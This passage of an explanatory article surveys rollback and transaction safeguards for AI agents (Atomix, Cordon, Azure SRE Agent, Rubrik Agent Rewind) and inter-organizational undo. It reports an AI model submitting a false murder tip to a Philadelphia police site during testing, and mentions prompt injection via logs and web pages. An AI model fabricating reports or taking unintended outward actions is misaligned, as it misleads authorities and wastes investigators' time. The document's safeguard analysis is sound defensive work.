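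The models all date from 2024. A newer model might find the right repair on its first attempt more often, which would make retries less useful, but undoing a wrong repair would still limit the damage. The research review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found that the evidence for rollback and similar safeguards in agent applications comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

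### Atomix: holding an email until the job succeeds

STRATUS can reject a command that has no undo, but a shop can't refuse to send email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, group an agent's tool calls into a transaction and delay the ones that nobody can take back. Their example is an agent that books a holiday:

| Tool call | What Atomix does at once | If the flight booking fails |
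|---|---|---|
| Reserve a hotel | Makes the reservation | Cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Reserve a car | Makes the reservation | Cancels it |
| Email the traveller | Holds the email and tells the agent that it is in a queue | Discards it |

The developer writes an adapter of about 17 lines of code for each tool, which classifies the tool's effects and gives the compensating action if there is one. The agent doesn't make these decisions. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the transaction to new calls and checks whether it can commit.

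The check prevents agents from acting on outdated information. Suppose one agent is cancelling order 812 while another is changing its delivery address. Atomix numbers the transactions in order, so the cancellation might be number 5 and the address change number 6. For each resource r, such as this order, it also keeps a "frontier", which shows how far earlier work on r has finished. Transaction T, with number e(T), can commit only when

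```
frontier(r) ≥ e(T)   for every r that T read or changed
```

The frontier for order 812 can't reach 6 until the cancellation has finished. Atomix then detects that the second agent read the order before its cancellation, so it aborts the address change and makes the agent start again from the current record. In a simulation with four agents, locking the record only during each tool call allowed an average of 4.9 conflicting changes per run, while Atomix allowed none in 100 runs.

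In another experiment, Mohammadi and colleagues created 500 situations in which a job failed or lost its purpose and the agent's email should not go out:

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transactions | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restarting from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email tool misclassified | 300 |

The saga did badly because it sends first and compensates later. Every method delivered the 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older methods also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. As the last row shows, the protection depends on a developer labelling every tool correctly.

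When 30% of tool calls failed in simulated customer service tasks, the agent finished 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix and 16 with checkpoints, which is effectively a tie. It finished only 0–7% cleanly with the saga and the other methods. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the 30% failure rate to stress the systems, and real tools should fail much less often.

Atomix can't help if the agent needs a reply before it can continue. For example, an agent asking a supplier whether a part is available has to send the email, because a notice that the email is queued doesn't answer the question. Two irreversible calls in one transaction are also a problem, because if Atomix sends the first email and the mail server rejects the second, Atomix can only record that the job is half finished.

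A job can also finish without errors and still be wrong. Atomix lets a developer add a check before the commit but doesn't supply one. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) focuses on that check. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them, and drafts a message to colleagues from the summary. Each step looks reasonable, but the message may reveal the key. Cordon tracks which results came from which sources and examines the whole chain before it releases the message. It stopped all 45 risky jobs in its tests, compared with 14 for methods modelled on existing defences.

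### Azure SRE Agent and Agent Rewind

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent does similar work to STRATUS on customers' live cloud services. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe what they learned from a year of running it. The agent has narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and a person approves actions that change the system.

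Mehta and Agarwal think people should keep approving irreversible actions with serious consequences. If they have to approve everything else too, they are still operating the system "one click at a time". The design therefore assumes that the agent will eventually do something wrong, perhaps because an attacker has planted instructions in a log. It puts controls in the surrounding software, where the agent can't reach them.

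This is a concrete description of a working product, but it comes from the company that sells it and gives no evidence about how often the agent makes mistakes. Restrictions also limit what an agent can do without reversing what it has already done. A credential that expires after ten minutes limits how long a hijacked agent can act, but the agent may need only one second to delete a database.

In August 2025, Rubrik, which sells backup and security software, announced Agent Rewind as the first product to let companies "safely and confidently undo" unwanted actions by AI agents. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Rubrik Hits 'Undo' on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) describes it as tracking, auditing and rolling back what agents do. According to identifyyou.in's *Rubrik unveils 'undo button' for AI agent mistakes*, Agent Rewind links each action to the prompt, plan and tool behind it, and uses Rubrik's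 existing service to restore files and databases.

Restoring files and databases from backups is well established, and a record of which prompt led to which change would help an administrator choose what to restore. The claim that this undoes an agent's actions "safely" is marketing until Rubrik supports it with technical detail or tests. A shop considering the product should ask whether rewinding its database would also discard the 1,200 orders, and what would happen to emails and payments.

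### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). It filled in the site's form, writing as someone who recalled seeing a person "matching the description" near the scene.

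Claude had instructions not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic could have restored the test machine to its state before the task, but Claude's false tip would still have been in police records.

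The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That seems fair as a description of the outcome, but here it was the spam filter that prevented harm. If a detective had spent a day looking for the imaginary witness, a later correction could not have recovered that time.

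Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was sent, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Telling the police was the closest it came to a compensating action, and the police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic shut down the testing process and turned off Claude's internet access in all internal tests until it could show that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

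Holding back irreversible calls, as Atomix does, could have stopped the tip, but only if the software had identified it as irreversible. A tool called "send email" is easy to classify, but a web browser uses the same clicks to search a shop and to submit a police report, so an adapter would have to either hold every form or judge what each one does. Holding every form would be safer for a test on random websites, although it would stop many harmless tasks.

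### Rollback between organizations

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes building shared systems through which agents deal with other people and institutions. These would include rollbacks, which are ways to void or undo an agent's actions. Banks already do something similar when they reverse a fraudulent payment, and the proposal would extend the idea to other services that agents use.

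No single company could provide this. Suppose malicious text on a web page makes the shop's agent order 5,000 kettles from a supplier instead of 50. Cancelling the purchase needs several parties:

| Party | What it would have to do |
|---|---|
| The shop | Notice the mistake, identify the order and prove that the cancellation request is genuine |
| The supplier | Keep the order cancellable for a while and accept requests in an agreed format |
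| The payment company | Return the money and link the refund to the original payment |
| The delivery company | Stop or return the goods if they have already left |

Services could make this easier by taking orders in two stages, with a hold that expires unless the customer confirms it. Hotels and card companies often work this way already. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers generally lack the necessary support, and that software on the agent's side can't add it.

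The parties would also need to agree on a cancellation deadline and on who pays. A supplier that accepts cancellations for a week can't safely ship or restock until the week is over. If the supplier bears the cost, the shop has less reason to supervise its agent, and a dishonest buyer could blame an agent for a purchase they simply regret. A cancellation fee paid by the agent's owner would reduce both problems.

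All of this depends on someone noticing the mistake and telling the other parties affected. According to Khaleej Times, Axios reported after Anthropic's disclosures that the White House had required AI companies to notify those affected by security incidents and correct the problems. A fast channel for such notices would have helped the Philadelphia police more than any technical rollback, because they could have deleted the tip themselves once they knew it was false.
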